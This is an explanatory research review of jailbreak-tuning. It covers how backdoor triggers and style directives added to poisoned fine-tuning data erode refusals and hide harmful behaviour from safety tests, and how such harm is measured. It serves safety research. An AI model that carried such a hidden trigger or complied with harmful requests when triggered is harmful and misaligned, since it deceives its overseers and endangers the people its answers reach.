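# Backdoor triggers and style instructions in fine-tuning, and how they raise the harmfulness of language model outputs

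## What are backdoor triggers and style directives in fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model on a small set of example requests and answers. Companies use it to turn a general chatbot into a more specialized one, such as a tutor or a coding assistant. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, where the customer uploads the examples and the developer trains and hosts the model. Fine-tuning can also undo a model's safety training. If the examples pair harmful requests with compliant answers, the model begins to answer other harmful requests it would have refused before.

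A backdoor trigger is a word, phrase or passage, unrelated to the request, that a model learns to treat as a cue for a trained behaviour. A style directive is an instruction about the form of an answer, such as its tone or format, that does not mention safety. Neither looks dangerous by itself. But if someone adds one to every harmful training example, and again when using the model, the model's harmful behaviour may be harder to detect than if it had been trained on the bare examples. Or, as *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reports, its answers may be more harmful.

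### How refusals get in, and how they come out

A chatbot starts as a base model, which developers train to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large amount of text. A base model has no particular tendency to refuse harmful requests, so developers add one afterwards, usually in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on written examples, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. In preference-based training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train it to give answers that people rate more highly.

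Supervised fine-tuning matters most here, because it is also the tool that undoes the refusals. Take a request x and a target answer made of tokens y₁, y₂, and so on. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

which means raising the probability of each token of the answer, given the request and the part of the answer already written. Nothing in the formula concerns safety. With refusals as the target answers it makes refusing likelier, and with compliant answers to harmful requests it makes complying likelier. The probability also depends on everything in x, including words that have nothing to do with what the user wants. That dependence is what makes a trigger possible.

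Fine-tuning on very few harmful examples can make a model's outputs much more harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples and then gave it 330 harmful instructions that were not in the training set. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The share of answers with the worst rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8%, and with 100 examples it reached 91.8%. For Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with 10 examples and 80.0% with 100. These models are old, but the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is also vulnerable. *RefusalGuard* (May 2026) reports "rapid and systematic degradation" in the internal structure behind its refusals after fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples.

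Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which would explain why so few examples can undo it. On their test set, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers with one of two stock phrases of refusal or apology. When they forced the base model, which has had no safety training, to begin with a short apology and refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. If a model has learned little more than how to open a refusal, fine-tuning only has to change the opening. During harmful fine-tuning, the loss was largest on the first tokens, so the early updates mainly affected those tokens, and six update steps raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

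The best current evidence suggests that fine-tuned models can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, even when they comply with more of the harmful ones. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using only benign data. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them. The researchers had fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, on each original model, and they applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. A few tokens later, just before the answer begins, harmful requests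 had shifted towards the harmless side, and the shift was larger where compliance had risen more.

A probe shows what information a model's state carries, but not whether the model uses it. The training data here was also benign, though Cao and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same signal nearly unchanged after harmful fine-tuning. Still, the result fits the finding about first tokens, in that the distinction remains after fine-tuning but is less likely to lead to a refusal.

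### Poisoned data and what can be added to it

The glossary of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US standards institute NIST, defines poisoning as any attack in which an adversary interferes with a model during training, for instance by inserting malicious data. The report uses a separate term, "fine-tuning circumvention", for fine-tuning that removes refusals. The two overlap when an attacker hides harmful examples among a larger number of benign ones. The poisoning rate is the share of harmful examples in the combined set. In their main experiments, Murphy and colleagues use 100 harmful examples and 4,900 benign ones, a poisoning rate of 2%.

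The poisoning rate alone can be misleading. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mixtures containing 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples. Whether the attack worked depended largely on the number of poisoned examples and little on the amount of clean data. A fair comparison between two attacks therefore has to hold both the number of poisoned examples and the rate fixed.

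The simplest attack, raw harmful fine-tuning, trains a model on unmodified harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The attacks in this report add a backdoor trigger or style directive to the requests.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, demonstrates a backdoor trigger with a harmless task, training small models to name capital cities. The user often suggests an answer, sometimes a wrong one, and the model learns to give the right capital regardless. In a fraction of the examples, Khilar puts a short, meaningless phrase before the question and changes the target answer to whatever the user suggested. After training, if a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima. If the phrase comes before the same question, the model answers Quito. The model can learn both behaviors because the presence or absence of the phrase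 determines which answer is correct in training.

Triggers come in many forms. Murphy and colleagues use a string of random words, an unrelated paragraph and a statement of the date. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prefer to think of triggers as conditional patterns in their survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, because a topic or a language can serve as well as a fixed string. According to the NIST glossary, a trigger must also be rare in normal use, or users will discover the behaviour by accident and grow suspicious. But a trigger need not look strange. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) uses an ordinary instruction about how to format a multiple-choice answer as a trigger.

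That last case is close to a style directive, except that random words contain no instruction. A request for a formal tone, or for an explanation that a small child could follow, changes what a good answer looks like, and an ordinary model will follow it without special training. Murphy and colleagues chose such directives because they do not directly conflict with the model's safety training and do not work as jailbreaks by themselves.

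A jailbreak prompt is wording meant to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Some jailbreak prompts make the model's helpfulness training conflict with its safety training, for example by forbidding it to apologise or decline. Others put the request in a form that safety training covered poorly, such as a cipher or a language with little training data. Jailbreak-tuning covers any fine-tuning on harmful examples that all carry the same trigger, style directive or jailbreak prompt, which the attacker then reuses at test time.

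Style directives and jailbreak prompts can overlap. Vassilev and colleagues list "style injection" as a jailbreak technique in which an attacker asks for simple or unprofessional language. Refusals usually come in professional prose, so the request makes a refusal less likely. The same instruction could be a harmless style directive for one model and a weak jailbreak prompt for another. One of the directives in *Jailbreak-Tuning* is also not purely about style, since it describes an ordinary audience and refers to inoffensive content. Whether a given phrase is harmless should be tested on the untuned model, before any harmful training.

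### Stealth and severity

Security researchers usually treat a trigger as a means of concealment. In their 2023 paper, Qi and colleagues describe a backdoored model as a function with two branches, one that behaves as the model's owner expects and another that does what the attacker wants when the trigger is present. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who wants high success with the trigger and unchanged behaviour without it. This helps the attacker because a developer who tests the model with a list of harmful requests will see refusals and will not guess the phrase that switches them off.

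Attackers can deliberately train this concealment into a model. In both of those studies, the fine-tuning set contained equal numbers of harmful requests with the trigger, paired with compliant answers, and without it, paired with refusals, which taught the model to comply when the trigger was present and refuse otherwise.

Concealment is separate from how harmful the answers are. To distinguish the two, let H(a,b) be the mean harmfulness of a model's answers to a fixed set of harmful requests, on whatever scale the researchers use. Here a is 1 if the harmful training examples carried the trigger and 0 if they did not, and b is 1 if the test requests carry it and 0 if they do not. The same notation applies to style directives.

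| | Test requests without the trigger | Test requests with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples without the trigger | H(0,0): raw harmful fine-tuning | H(0,1): control |
| Harmful examples with the trigger | H(1,0): low if the attack is stealthy | H(1,1): the attack as intended |

Stealth means a low H(1,0). Severity is how harmful the answers are under the conditions the attacker intends, and the severity gain from the trigger is H(1,1) − H(0,0). The usual backdoor measures are not enough to calculate this gain. Khilar, for example, reports how often the model misbehaves with the trigger and how often it answers correctly without it. Both figures describe a model trained with the trigger, which is the bottom row of the table, but calculating the gain also requires H(0,0), from the top row.

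The control H(0,1) helps to explain a gain once there is one, because the gain splits into two parts:

H(1,1) − H(0,0) = [H(0,1) − H(0,0)] + [H(1,1) − H(0,1)].

The first bracket is the effect of adding the phrase at test time to a model that never saw it in training. The second is the effect of training with the phrase. The first bracket matters a good deal for style directives, because a directive can change the score by changing the answer. For example, an explanation for a small child may be less specific, and so less useful to a criminal. The other control is to give the trigger to the untuned model. If its answers are already harmful, the phrase is acting as a jailbreak prompt.

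Three invented attacks, scored from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as harmful as possible), show how the measures come apart.

| Invented attack | Untuned model with trigger | H(0,0) | H(0,1) | H(1,0) | H(1,1) | Severity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.75 | +0.35 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.75 | +0.35 |

Attack A is stealthy but not more severe. Its trigger is very effective, raising harmfulness from 0.05 to 0.70, but an attacker who cared only about harmful answers would do better with raw harmful fine-tuning. Attack B is more severe but not stealthy. Its trigger adds 0.35, but the model also gives harmful answers without it, so a routine safety test would expose the attack. Li and colleagues note that one attack can both install a backdoor and shift the model's safety behaviour in general. Attack C's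 trigger also adds 0.35, but the phrase produces almost all of that gain, 0.34, even in a model that was never trained on it.

Published experiments seldom measure every cell. In the main comparison in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, triggers and style directives appear only in training and testing together. This allows a comparison of H(1,1) with H(0,0), but it doesn't measure stealth or split the gain into its parts. The 2023 backdoor experiment by Qi and colleagues comes closer to measuring every cell. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples with a trigger and 100 refusals without it. The model's answers received the worst rating 4.2% of the time without the trigger and 63.3% with it, so the attack was stealthy. Raw harmful fine-tuning on 100 examples had given 91.8%. Against that baseline, the severity gain is minus 28.5 percentage points, much as in attack A.

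The baseline is open to dispute, however. The backdoored model had also trained on 100 refusals, and when Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safety examples into the raw harmful set, the rate was only 23.0%. Against that baseline, the gain is 40.3 points. This second baseline matches the backdoored model's training data more closely, but it trains the model both to answer harmful requests and to refuse them, without the trigger to indicate when to do which. The gain therefore shows that a trigger can keep refusals from weakening the harmful training they are mixed with, which is a weaker claim than that the trigger makes the harmful examples themselves more potent. Testing the stronger claim requires two training sets that differ only in the trigger and contain no refusals.

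## How is the harmfulness of a fine-tuned model measured?

Calculating the severity gain, H(1,1) − H(0,0), requires a number for how harmful each set of answers is. Researchers usually send the model a fixed list of harmful requests and have a second language model, the judge, rate each answer. The choice of judge matters a lot because a trigger or style directive can change an answer's wording as well as its content, and the rating may reflect both.

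### The StrongREJECT score

Murphy and colleagues measure harmfulness with the StrongREJECT benchmark. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to replace judges that counted almost any answer without a refusal as a successful jailbreak. The benchmark has 313 harmful requests in six categories, such as violence and disinformation, and the leading models of the time refused them. A person with internet access could answer each request within an hour, so a model's answers are easy to check.

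The judge reads the request and the answer, writes out some reasoning and gives three ratings. The refusal rating, r, is 1 if the answer is a refusal and 0 if it isn't. Specificity, s, and convincingness, c, each run from 1 to 5. The score is

score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8.

The original paper writes this as (1 − refused) times the mean of the two quality ratings, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The rescaled ratings are (s − 1)/4 and (c − 1)/4, and their mean is (s + c − 2)/8, so the two versions are equivalent. A refusal scores 0, and so does a compliant answer with the lowest rating for both qualities.

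Models that behave very differently can have the same average score. Suppose a model complies with 60% of requests, and every compliant answer gets 4 for specificity and 4 for convincingness. Each compliant answer scores (4 + 4 − 2)/8 = 0.75 and each refusal scores 0, so the average is 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. A model that complies with 90% of requests but gets 3s on both scales also averages 0.45, as does one that complies with 45% and gets 5s.

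Publishing the average ratings helps, but multiplying them together may not give back the average score. Take a model that receives two requests. It refuses one in polished prose, which the judge rates 1 for specificity and 5 for convincingness, and answers the other with a 5 for both. The scores are 0 and 1, so the average is 0.5. But the refusal rate is 50% and the average ratings are 3 and 5, and putting those into the formula gives 0.5 × 6/8 = 0.375. The refusal's low specificity has pulled down the average, although it has no bearing on how good the compliant answer was. If q stands for (s + c − 2)/8, then

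mean of (1 − r)q = mean of (1 − r) × mean of q + covariance of (1 − r) and q.

The covariance is positive when compliant answers get higher quality ratings than refusals. It drops out of the calculation if researchers average the quality ratings over compliant answers only. A GPT-4 result from Murphy and colleagues shows the discrepancy. With the style directive that describes an ordinary audience, the refusal rate was 39.2%, average convincingness was 4.04 and average specificity was 3.55. The product calculated from these averages is 0.42, but the reported average score is 0.46.

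### Attack success rate

Many studies instead report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge counts as answered. The judge gives either a yes or no, or a graded rating that the researchers convert to a yes or no by choosing a threshold. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported such rates for GPT-3.5 Turbo, counting only the answers that received the worst of five ratings.

A success threshold can hide or exaggerate an increase in severity. Suppose an attack counts as successful when the answer's StrongREJECT score is above 0.5. If a trigger raises every answer's score from 0.55 to 0.95, the attack success rate stays at 100%. If it raises every score from 0.45 to 0.55, the rate jumps from 0% to 100%.

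The result also depends heavily on the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests, and judged the results in three ways. One kind of jailbreak translated the requests into languages with little training data. Its success rate was 96.0% under a keyword check, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a Qwen3 model judged the answers using the StrongREJECT instructions. The researchers read 50 of the final answers from one model, and 31 were just translations of the request back into English.

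Which judge is stricter depends on the attack. A third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, gave the translation attack 62.7%, far above the Qwen3 judge's score. For an attack that wraps requests in layers of fiction, the classifier gave 0% and the Qwen3 judge gave 37.3%.

Researchers also have to decide how many attempts to allow. Many studies count a request as answered if any of K attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

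1 − (1 − p)^K.

A model that answers a request 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of answering it at least once in 90 attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a published comparison in which one method had 392 attempts at each request and the other had one. The success rates were 89% and 31%, and the original researchers had concluded that the first method was more effective. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of their 50 requests 100 times without a jailbreak. The success rate was 100% according to the keyword check, 50% according to the Qwen3 judge, and about 42% according to the researchers' own informal reading.

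Chouldechova and colleagues discuss jailbreak prompts and exclude fine-tuning attacks, but the same arithmetic applies to both. A comparison between a trigger and raw harmful fine-tuning should allow both methods the same number of answers per request. Murphy and colleagues did this when they compared jailbreak-tuning with prompts that normally rely on many attempts, and allowed those prompts only one attempt.

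Harmfulness scores can also mislead when the test requests are not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about politics from a published test set, and judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of them. An untuned model will answer many requests like the other nine, so they raise the score of every version of the model and leave less room for a trigger to raise it further.

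### Does the behaviour depend on the exact trigger?

In their 2025 poisoning experiments, Souly and colleagues use three measures of how closely a trained behaviour follows its trigger. For a model that has learned to answer harmful requests containing the trigger, trigger accuracy is the share of those requests that it answers. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of harmful requests it refuses when they contain a phrase similar to the trigger. Clean accuracy is the share it refuses when they contain no added phrase. An attacker wants all three to be high.

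The combination is more informative than any one of them, as these invented results show.

| What the model has learned | Trigger accuracy | Near-trigger accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| To comply when it sees the exact phrase | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| To comply when it sees any odd phrase | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| To comply with nearly everything | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to respond to a trigger of three Latin-sounding words, and near-trigger and clean accuracy both stayed high, as in the top row. For a style directive, a suitable near-trigger would be an instruction to use a different tone. Low near-trigger accuracy would then matter in practice, because ordinary users often ask for a particular tone and could set off the behaviour by accident.

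Trigger accuracy is the attack success rate in the H(1,1) condition, and clean accuracy is one minus the attack success rate in the H(1,0) condition. As with Khilar's figures, calculating the severity gain would also require H(0,0).

### Why test capability too?

A model can comply with every request and still be of little use to an attacker. In 2024, Souly and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts tend to make a model's answers worse. They tested 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained it not to refuse, so differences in its scores had to come from the quality of its answers. The jailbreaks that were best at getting safety-trained models to comply tended to lower Dolphin's scores. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on harmless multiple-choice questions. Murphy and colleagues cite *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), by Nikolić and colleagues, as further evidence of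 this trade-off between compliance and answer quality.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can do lasting damage. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) looked for the fine-tuning settings that gave Qwen3-8B the highest StrongREJECT score, regardless of other effects on the model. The model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, an exam covering 14 subjects with ten options per question, fell from 59% to 18%. Guessing would get about 10%. A model in that state may sound willing and convincing while knowing very little.

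Hossain and colleagues limited how much capability a model could lose. For most combinations of model and attack, they ran 40 trials with different settings, such as the learning rate and the number of training steps. They discarded every trial in which MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by more than 10%, and reported the highest StrongREJECT score among the rest. The 10% is relative, so a model that starts at 59% may fall to about 53%. The reported score is a worst case and is likely a little too high, because the highest of 40 noisy scores is partly due to luck. Attacks are therefore comparable only if they had a similar number of trials.

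MMLU-Pro is also an imperfect measure of the skills an attacker wants. When accuracy on it fell by at least 10%, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases, depending on the test. But changes in MMLU-Pro did not correlate with changes in LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, so a model that stays within the MMLU-Pro limit may still have lost skills that matter for misuse.

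Formatting can distort capability scores too. One version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained to resist tampering, scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack. In 22% of its answers it gave no option letter, usually writing out the option's text instead, and the automatic marker counted these answers as wrong. When a language model marked the answers instead, the score rose to 24%. Murphy and colleagues used a language model to extract the letters because their fine-tuned models presented answers in different ways. Without that step, a trigger that only changed a model's formatting could appear to have made the model less capable.

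### How far can researchers trust the judge?

Souly and colleagues tested the StrongREJECT judge against human ratings in 2024. Five people rated 1,361 answers, and the researchers treated the median rating of each answer as correct. On a 0-to-1 scale, the judge's scores were 0.012 too high on average, while those of a keyword check were 0.484 too high. The judge's average error per answer, regardless of direction, was 0.077, but it was 0.196 among answers that people had rated as at least partly harmful. The larger figure is more relevant to fine-tuned models, which often comply with most requests. Random errors of this size mostly cancel out over many answers, but errors that depend on how an answer is written will not cancel out when the sets of answers being compared differ in style.

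Chouldechova and colleagues show how such errors can produce a difference from nothing. Let α be the true share of successes, TPR the share of true successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected attack success rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose two models both answer half of the harmful requests, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. For the first model, the judge's TPR is 0.76 and its FPR is 0.16, so the measured rate is 46%. For the second, the TPR is 0.90 and the FPR is 0.30, so the measured rate is 60%. If the second model were the one with the trigger, the trigger would appear to raise the success rate by 14 percentage points even though it had no effect on the true rate.

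This could clearly happen with style directives. For instance, a judge may rate a formal answer as more convincing even if the model is no more willing to help. Some ordinary triggers carry the same risk. The training answers for the date trigger in *Jailbreak-Tuning* begin with a statement that a complete answer will follow, and a model that has learned this opening will include it in the answers the judge rates.

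Some evidence suggests that tone alone can affect ratings. Nguyen and colleagues had three small models rate the quality of ordinary answers from 1 to 10, then rate versions with a different emotional tone but, as far as possible, the same information. A fearful tone lowered the three models' average ratings by 0.44, 0.86 and 1.95 points. These models rated general quality and were weaker than the models that usually judge harmfulness, so the experiment doesn't show that StrongREJECT has the same weakness. Researchers could check this by rewriting the triggered answers in a plain style and scoring them again. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each attack.

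Reporting refusal and quality separately also helps. Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 with two kinds of jailbreak prompt, one asking for answers in a cipher and the other presenting the request as part of safe research. After three passes through the training data, the refusal rates were almost equal, at 52.9% for the cipher and 52.1% for the research framing. But the StrongREJECT score was only 0.20 for the cipher, compared with 0.36 for the research framing, because the answers in cipher were much less specific and convincing. A style directive that raises the score by lowering the refusal rate has weakened the model's safety training, but one that raises it without changing the refusal rate may only have made the answers more polished.

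The same breakdown can keep a weak model from being mistaken for a safe one. In maliciously tampered models, Hossain and colleagues measured an average score of 0.76 for the smallest Qwen3 base model and 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Their refusal rates were similar, at 12% and 10%, so most of the difference in score came from the small model's poorer answers.

An answer can score high for quality and still not work. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that StrongREJECT can detect whether an answer is direct and clear, but does not assess whether it is correct or complete. The requests are also for information that a person could find within an hour. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that a model has stopped refusing, but weak evidence that it could help with something an attacker couldn't easily look up.

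Harmfulness scores also have a maximum of 1, so if raw harmful fine-tuning already scores 0.90, a trigger can add at most 0.10. Murphy and colleagues report that their strongest attacks come close to the maximum. A small gain in that range is hard to interpret, because the trigger may have had little effect or the score may have been too high already to show a larger one.

Other safety tests agree only partly with StrongREJECT. Hossain and colleagues compared how much each test's score changed after tampering, across 48 combinations of model and attack. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the combinations identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The correlation with StrongREJECT was 0.71 for JailbreakBench, 0.66 for SafetyGap (which covers biological, chemical and cyber attacks) and 0.54 for Policy-Eval. Policy-Eval is the 1-to-5 rating that Qi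 and colleagues used in 2023, so its low correlation is a reason not to compare their results directly with those in *Jailbreak-Tuning*.

Two versions of the same judge can also give different scores. StrongREJECT can be run by prompting a large model or by using a small model trained to imitate the large model's scores. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average score across malicious attacks was 0.85 with the large model and 0.76 with the small one. If two studies used different versions, readers could mistake that 0.09 gap for an increase in severity. Both versions ranked the models in the same order within the Qwen3 and Llama families, so comparisons are safer when they use a single version.

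### How certain are the scores and rankings?

Murphy and colleagues test every attack on the same 60 requests. With that many requests, the 95% margin of error on an average score is at most about 0.13, which occurs when half the answers score 0 and half score 1. With all 313 StrongREJECT requests, the maximum would be about 0.06.

Collecting more answers to the same requests adds less information than collecting the same number of unrelated answers. Some requests are easier than others for any attack, so scores for the same request tend to be similar. Suppose researchers collect 10 answers to each of 60 requests, and scores for the same request have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average score is then 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large as it would be for 600 unrelated answers, so the 600 answers carry about as much information as 109 unrelated ones. Murphy and colleagues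 allow for this by clustering their standard errors by request, which treats each request, rather than each answer, as the independent unit.

Testing two attacks on the same requests makes their scores easier to compare, because a hard request lowers both scores and part of its effect cancels out. Suppose the scores under each attack have a standard deviation of 0.4, and the correlation between the two attacks across 60 requests is 0.5. The 95% margin of error on the difference in mean scores is then about 0.10. A researcher who ignored the pairing would calculate a margin of 0.14 and could mistake a real gain of 0.12 for noise.

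Murphy and colleagues also report confidence intervals for ranks, using a method from Mogstad and colleagues (2020). Sorting attacks by score alone makes the order look more certain than it is. A rank interval gives the range of places an attack could plausibly hold. With ten attacks, if none is clearly better than a given attack and seven are clearly worse, its interval runs from first to third place. For the category with the highest scores, the researchers used wider intervals that hold for all the attacks at once, because the top-ranked attack probably owes some of its score to luck. Ranks don't measure how far apart the scores are, however. An attack can be reliably first by 0.02 or by 0.40, so a claim about severity needs an interval for the difference in scores.

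Clustering by request accounts for the choice of requests, but not for chance in training. Fine-tuning the same model again with the examples in a different order can give a somewhat different score. Souly and colleagues (2025) repeated each fine-tuning run five times and highlighted the median. If a study trains only one model with the trigger and one without, its results can't show how much of the gap between them would remain if the training were repeated.

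## Do triggers make fine-tuning attacks more harmful, or only harder to notice?

On several commercial models, triggers and style directives made fine-tuning attacks more harmful. Murphy and colleagues found that models refused fewer harmful requests and scored higher on StrongREJECT when the harmful training examples and the test requests carried the same trigger or directive. Where the published figures allow a breakdown, most of the increase in score came from fewer refusals. It is less clear whether triggers and directives also make the attacks harder to notice, because the researchers tested this for one jailbreak prompt but not for any trigger or style directive.

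### How did the experiment work?

The idea came from earlier work on poisoned data. In *Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues mainly asked whether larger models learn harmful behaviour faster than smaller ones, but they also fine-tuned GPT models on harmful examples that all contained the same jailbreak prompt. In a shorter account, *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* (2024), they report that this lowered refusal rates by 40 percentage points or more compared with ordinary harmful fine-tuning. They tried a backdoor trigger only in a preliminary experiment, which left open whether an irrelevant phrase could have a similar effect.

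Murphy and colleagues then compared several kinds of added text on seven models. Four came from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions), two from Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash) and one from Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku). They also ran a few of the tests on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for which the full set would have cost too much. All nine models are now old, and the newest, GPT-4.1, came out in April 2025. In several cases the newer models were more vulnerable than the older ones, so there is no particular reason to think the problem faded in later models, but these results can't show that it persisted.

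The main training sets had a poisoning rate of 2%, and each model trained on its set for three epochs. *Illusory Safety*, an interim report by Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025), had used 2% for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku but trained Gemini 1.5 Pro only on harmful examples, which made scores hard to compare between models. Using the same rate for every model removes that problem. After training, each model answered the same 60 StrongREJECT requests, and GPT-4o mini judged the answers.

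The added text came in four kinds: three triggers, three style directives, three jailbreak prompts that set helpfulness against safety (which Murphy and colleagues call competing objectives), and six jailbreak prompts that asked for answers in a cipher or a little-used language. The researchers combined these into ten pairings of training and test conditions.

| Harmful training examples | Test requests | Phrases tested |
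|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | Unmodified | – |
| None (untuned model) | With a cipher or language prompt | 6 |
| None (untuned model) | With a competing-objectives prompt | 3 |
| Unmodified | Unmodified | – |
| Unmodified | With a cipher or language prompt | 6 |
| Unmodified | With a competing-objectives prompt | 3 |
| With a trigger | With the same trigger | 3 |
| With a style directive | With the same directive | 3 |
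| With a cipher or language prompt | With the same prompt | 6 |
| With a competing-objectives prompt | With the same prompt | 3 |

The fourth row is raw harmful fine-tuning, H(0,0), and the last four rows are versions of H(1,1). The table also includes H(0,1), where the phrase appears only at test time, for jailbreak prompts but not for triggers or style directives.

### What happened to the scores?

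GPT-4o, the clearest example, scored about 0.35 after raw harmful fine-tuning and 0.7 or more after fine-tuning with style directives, a severity gain of at least 0.35. This gain is too large to be explained by the choice of test requests. With 60 requests, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two scores is at most about 0.18, even ignoring that both models answered the same requests.

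Chance variation in training is harder to rule out. Each of the three directives needed its own fine-tuned model, so the higher figure does not depend on a single run. But Murphy and colleagues do not report repeating the raw run, and an unusually mild result there would inflate the gain for all three directives.

The paper reports that triggers containing no instruction also raised scores and lowered refusal rates on the main models, but it gives no worked example like the one for GPT-4o. In a separate test on Gemini 1.5 Pro, where every training example was harmful, fine-tuning with random words added produced a more harmful model than fine-tuning without them. The effect was inconsistent on two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.

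The provider's checks blocked raw harmful fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, so there is no baseline H(0,0) to subtract and the model can't be included in the comparison. Its scores show that jailbreak-tuning can make the model harmful, but not that the added text made the training more potent.

The higher scores mostly reflect fewer refusals. Across the main runs, a model's StrongREJECT score closely followed the share of requests it didn't refuse. The cipher and language prompts were the exceptions, with lower scores than their refusal rates would suggest, probably because the models wrote worse answers in those forms.

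### Did GPT-4 refuse less, or answer better?

The GPT-4 results can be examined more closely because Murphy and colleagues published refusal rates alongside the scores. They poisoned 0.5% of the data, or 25 examples in 5,000. At that rate, raw harmful fine-tuning leaves most of GPT-4's refusals in place, so an added phrase could still make the model much more harmful. These are the results after three passes through the data.

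| Text added in training and testing | Refusal rate | StrongREJECT score | Average score when the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw harmful fine-tuning) | 94.8% | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| Sentence stating the year | 67.9% | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Neutral-context directive | 39.2% | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Research-framing jailbreak prompt | 52.1% | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Cipher jailbreak prompt | 52.9% | 0.20 | 0.42 |

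The neutral-context directive is the style directive that describes an ordinary audience. The last column is the StrongREJECT score divided by the share of requests the model answered. Because every refusal scores 0, this gives the average score of the answered requests.

The sentence stating the year raised the severity score by 0.19, to 0.22, and the neutral-context directive raised it by 0.43, to 0.46. To reach either score, GPT-4 had to answer many more requests, not just give better answers. After raw harmful fine-tuning, it answered only 5.2% of the requests, so its score would have been at most 0.052 even if every answer had been perfect.

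The answers may also have improved, but the evidence is weak. The raw model's average of 0.58 comes from only about three answers, and because the published score is rounded, the true average could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.67. The gap was wider after four and five passes, when the raw model's answers averaged about 0.5 and those of the model trained with the year sentence averaged about 0.8, but each raw average still comes from only six or seven answers. The two models also answered different numbers of requests, and a model that complies only occasionally may do so on requests that allow little harmful detail.

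The paper's average quality ratings don't establish whether triggers make fine-tuning attacks more harmful, because the averages include refusals. Specificity rises from 2.00 with raw harmful fine-tuning to 2.75 with the year sentence and 3.55 with the neutral-context directive, while convincingness falls from 4.43 to 4.19 and 4.04. A drop in the number of polished but unspecific refusals could alone produce both changes.

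GPT-4 refused less often with the neutral-context directive than with the research-framing prompt, which also explains why the directive scored higher. When GPT-4 did answer, the average scores were almost identical, at 0.76 and 0.75.

Further training did not close the gaps. The gain from the year sentence was 0.19, 0.18 and 0.20 after three, four and five passes, and the gain from the neutral-context directive was 0.43, 0.49 and 0.44. These figures probably come from successive stages of the same training runs rather than from independent repetitions.

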